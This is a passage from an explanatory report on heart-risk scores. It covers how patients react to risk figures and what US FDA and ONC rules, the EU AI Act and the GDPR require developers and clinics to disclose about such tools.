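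Telling people their risk doesn't seem to make them anxious on average. Jin and colleagues found no significant effect on anxiety or depression in the digital trials. In four trials in the Cochrane review, adverse events were slightly rarer among people given a risk score (1.9% versus 2.7%). The difference could be due to chance, and the trials defined adverse events differently.

People who get bad news can be distressed even when the average person is not. In a survey of 1,303 people ten weeks after they used Australia's online heart age calculator, 13% said their result had made them very anxious and 12% said it had made them very worried. Respondents whose heart age was above their real age were more anxious than the others but about equally motivated, so the worry may not have helped some of them. Fewer than one in 250 users of the calculator answered the survey, so these percentages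 may not hold for users in general.

Other people learn that their risk is much lower than they feared. In a British study, women estimated their own ten-year risk at 29.5% on average, while the calculated average was 3.5%. Their relief would be justified, but a low number can also be misleading. In the invented formula, a 40-year-old smoker with the reference person's blood pressure and cholesterol has a risk of only 3.2%, but that is twice the risk of a similar non-smoker. A smoker who sees only the 3.2% might decide there is no hurry to quit.

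Even a high number can reassure a patient who doesn't know what counts as high. Many participants in the British study thought a high risk meant more than 50%, so the invented patient's 32% would not seem high to them.

There is less evidence on fatalism, the belief that nothing one does will make a difference. The only psychological effect that Bakhit and colleagues could pool was decisional conflict, or how uncertain and uninformed people feel about a choice. Risk information reduced it, but a person can feel well informed and still see no point in acting. In recorded British consultations, some patients dismissed their doctor's suggestions after hearing their risk. VIPVIZA's letter addressed fatalism by telling people they could influence the disease.

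People who are less comfortable with numbers may benefit least. In the American survey, respondents whose self-rated numeracy was one standard deviation below average had about 25% lower odds of intending to follow a recommendation. For the baseline respondent, that lowers the chance of intending to follow it from 89% to 85%, a bigger drop than from using AI. The pattern held across all three sources of advice, so it may reflect attitudes to medical care in general more than difficulty with risk figures. But a chart that divides a risk into percentage points is harder to read than a single percentage, and developers who test such a chart only on people confident with numbers could overlook patients who struggle to understand it.

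## What the law requires risk tools to show

In most cases, no AI or device law requires anyone to tell the hypothetical heart patient where the 32% came from. American rules cover what developers show to health professionals. European Union law gives patients some rights, but these rarely apply to a score that a doctor considers along with other information.

### The American test for decision support

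In the United States, software that helps to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of this category. The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions from the Act, all of which the software must meet:

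- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors, such as an electrocardiogram trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a blood pressure reading or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

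A developer who does not meet the fourth condition can still sell the software, but as a regulated device, so the condition is not a general duty to explain.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by stating in plain language who the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it works in general, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients and whether the software performs badly or is untested in some groups. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values. If the invented patient has never had a cholesterol test, for example, the output should show that the measurement is missing. The FDA expects this information even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary, though the guidance isn't binding and developers may satisfy the Act in other ways.

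Nearly all of this describes the model as a whole. The FDA comes closest to asking for an explanation of a single prediction in the guidance's example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers disclose the software's purpose, its intended users and the size of its training data (100,000 cases from ten sites). The FDA would still regulate it as a device, partly because the clinician can't find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A SHAP chart could show those variables, but the FDA doesn't prescribe a particular method.

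### How the FDA treats a heart risk score

In the FDA's view, a heart risk score fails the third condition because it gives one specific output instead of a list of options. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA's slides for a March webinar, applies this policy to a score based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. The invented formula uses similar inputs, so the FDA would probably treat a real version of it the same way.

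Small changes to the tool can alter its position:

| Tool | Position under the guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term heart risk, shown to a clinician | A device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | One specific output, with time to review its basis |
| Risk of an event in the next 24 hours | A regulated device | Too little time to review the basis |
| Long-term risk that also uses genetic variants of unproven relevance | A regulated device | Analyses a genetic pattern and relies on information without established relevance |
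| CaRi-Heart | A regulated device | Analyses a CT scan |
| Long-term heart risk with recommendations for the patient | A device, though other FDA policies may spare it from enforcement | The user is not a health professional |

The guidance doesn't specify a minimum time span. In its examples, a prediction of death within 90 days of a lung transplant is acceptable, but software that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure counts as time-critical.

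Critics dispute the FDA's reading of the Act. In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022), the law firm King & Spalding objected that the previous version of the guidance added requirements to the third condition that are not in the statute. Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar complaint in 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, which reports that the 2026 version has not caused the same backlash. The new version moves urgency from the third condition to the fourth, but a single specific output still fails the third. Developers of heart scores therefore depend on the FDA's promise not to enforce the rules, which the agency could withdraw without a change in the law.

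### What American health records disclose

A second set of rules applies to vendors of patient-record software who take part in a voluntary certification programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, these vendors have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply, as DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says the attributes cover who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it.

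The definition of a predictive tool is broad and includes any technology whose algorithms "derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction or recommendation, according to C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024). A plain regression score fitted to patient data, such as PREDICT, would qualify, as would a neural network. But the duty only covers tools that the vendor supplies as part of a certified product, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, so it doesn't apply to a public risk calculator that a doctor opens in another window.

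Users can see the disclosures on the screen, click through to them or follow a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The disclosures help answer "does it hold for people like me?", but they are the same for every patient, so they can't explain why this patient's risk is 32%.

The requirement is about to end. ONC published HTI-5, a deregulatory rule, on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic reports that the rule removes the source attributes and a separate duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

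A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were always the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good objection, because low use by clinicians is weak evidence against a document that a purchasing committee needs to read once. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the same information will have to require it in its contract.

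Nonalgorithmic concludes that for many tools outside FDA review, only the discrimination rule will remain. This is slightly overstated, since a tool exempt from device regulation must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. But its developer doesn't have to apply to the FDA before selling it, so the agency may never check whether the tool meets this requirement.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

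The European Union's AI Act sets a narrower requirement for explaining clinical AI than researchers often describe. Bergomi and colleagues, for example, state that any AI system used in clinical practice will have to give its users explanations of its reasoning.

The relevant duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Many diagnostic and risk prediction tools meet that test, but some tools used in clinics do not, such as a printed points table, which is not an AI system.

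For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups and describe the data. They must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output, disregard it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

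None of this requires a separate explanation of each prediction, although a developer might have to provide one if nobody could interpret the output without it. A tool that gives a well-documented ten-year risk, with no chart of how much each factor contributed, could still plausibly comply. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) describes the Act as based on principles instead of detailed prescriptions, which leaves development teams to decide what to build. It recommends showing how much each factor contributed to each patient's prediction, along with calibrated risks, estimates of uncertainty, results for subgroups and a plan for missing data.

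Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system, covering the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

However, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which does not include ordinary medical devices. It does include systems for emergency patient triage, for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and for pricing life and health insurance. The invented patient could therefore have a right to an explanation from a life insurer that used the 32% to set a premium, but not from a cardiologist who used the same figure to recommend a statin. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides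 a right to an explanation, or where EU or national law makes an exception.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk duties to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Many guides still give the original dates, so developers and clinics are better off checking the current consolidated text.

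### Explanations under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to clinics. If a decision with significant effects is based solely on automated processing, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. A doctor who considers the 32% risk estimate along with the patient's history and wishes is not making a solely automated decision.

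This rule can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a clinic that turned away everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, with staff merely confirming the result, might have to explain the score. The judgment was about credit, so it is uncertain how it applies to clinical scores.

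In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court described what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

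Printing the log-odds formula would probably fail this standard, although it describes the invented model perfectly. The answer to a what-if query might meet it: "with the same data but as a non-smoker, your predicted risk would have been 19%". This answer fairly describes how the clinic's software used the patient's data, but it would overstate the benefit of quitting, so it could satisfy the law on automated decisions and still be poor medical advice.

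Patients also have a more basic right, whether or not a decision is automated, to ask a clinic for the personal data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. A non-smoker recorded as a smoker could have that error corrected without any explanation of the model.

### Who would have to answer

The rules cover the patient's seven questions very unevenly:

| Question | FDA's fourth condition: developer to clinician | AI Act, high-risk systems: developer to clinic | GDPR, automated decisions: clinic to patient |
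|---|---|---|---|
| How high is the risk? | What the score is for | How to interpret the score | What the score means for the patient |
| How sure is the estimate? | Validation results | The system's accuracy | Nothing specific |
| Does it hold for people like me? | Who was in the data; untested groups | Performance in particular groups, where appropriate | Nothing specific |
| Why this number? | The key variables | Features that help to explain it, where applicable | How the patient's data led to the result |
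| What can change? | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | At most, how different data would have changed the result |
| Which test next? | Only which inputs are missing | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| What should I do? | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Software must meet the requirements in the American column to avoid regulation as a medical device, but patients cannot enforce them. Only the law in the last column gives patients a direct claim, and it covers only decisions that doctors seldom leave to software. For the final question, patients depend on older law, which generally requires doctors to discuss a treatment's benefits and harms before the patient agrees to it, whatever software the doctor used.

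### Whether review protects clinicians' judgment

The FDA argues for independent review because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This bias can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. A clinician who sees only "32%, treat" can do little except accept or ignore it. If they can also see that the cholesterol value is missing, or that nobody in the training data was over 75, they have a reason to disagree. Because the agency accepts that review has limits, it won't exempt tools for urgent decisions.

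Critics can object that the rule assumes clinicians will spot errors if they see the basis for a recommendation, when experiments with deliberately biased models suggest that they often don't. Bergomi and colleagues also warn of a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. This problem is especially serious for the American exemption, because a developer who makes a tool reviewable can avoid FDA assessment. If clinicians' review then fails to catch errors, patients lose one safeguard and gain little in return.

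The objection is weaker against disclosure itself. A description of the people in the training data could lead a hospital's staff to suspect that a formula overestimates risk in their healthier population, which a chart of contributions can't reveal. A check against local outcomes would then confirm the error. The staff are better placed to study the description and run the check than a doctor with ten minutes per patient, but the American rule that gave them a standard set of information ends on 28 December.

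Records of what happens after clinicians review a tool's output can reveal problems that no label would. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinical review raised the approval rate to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. The figures don't prove that the reviewers were right, but they show which decisions to examine. They became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.
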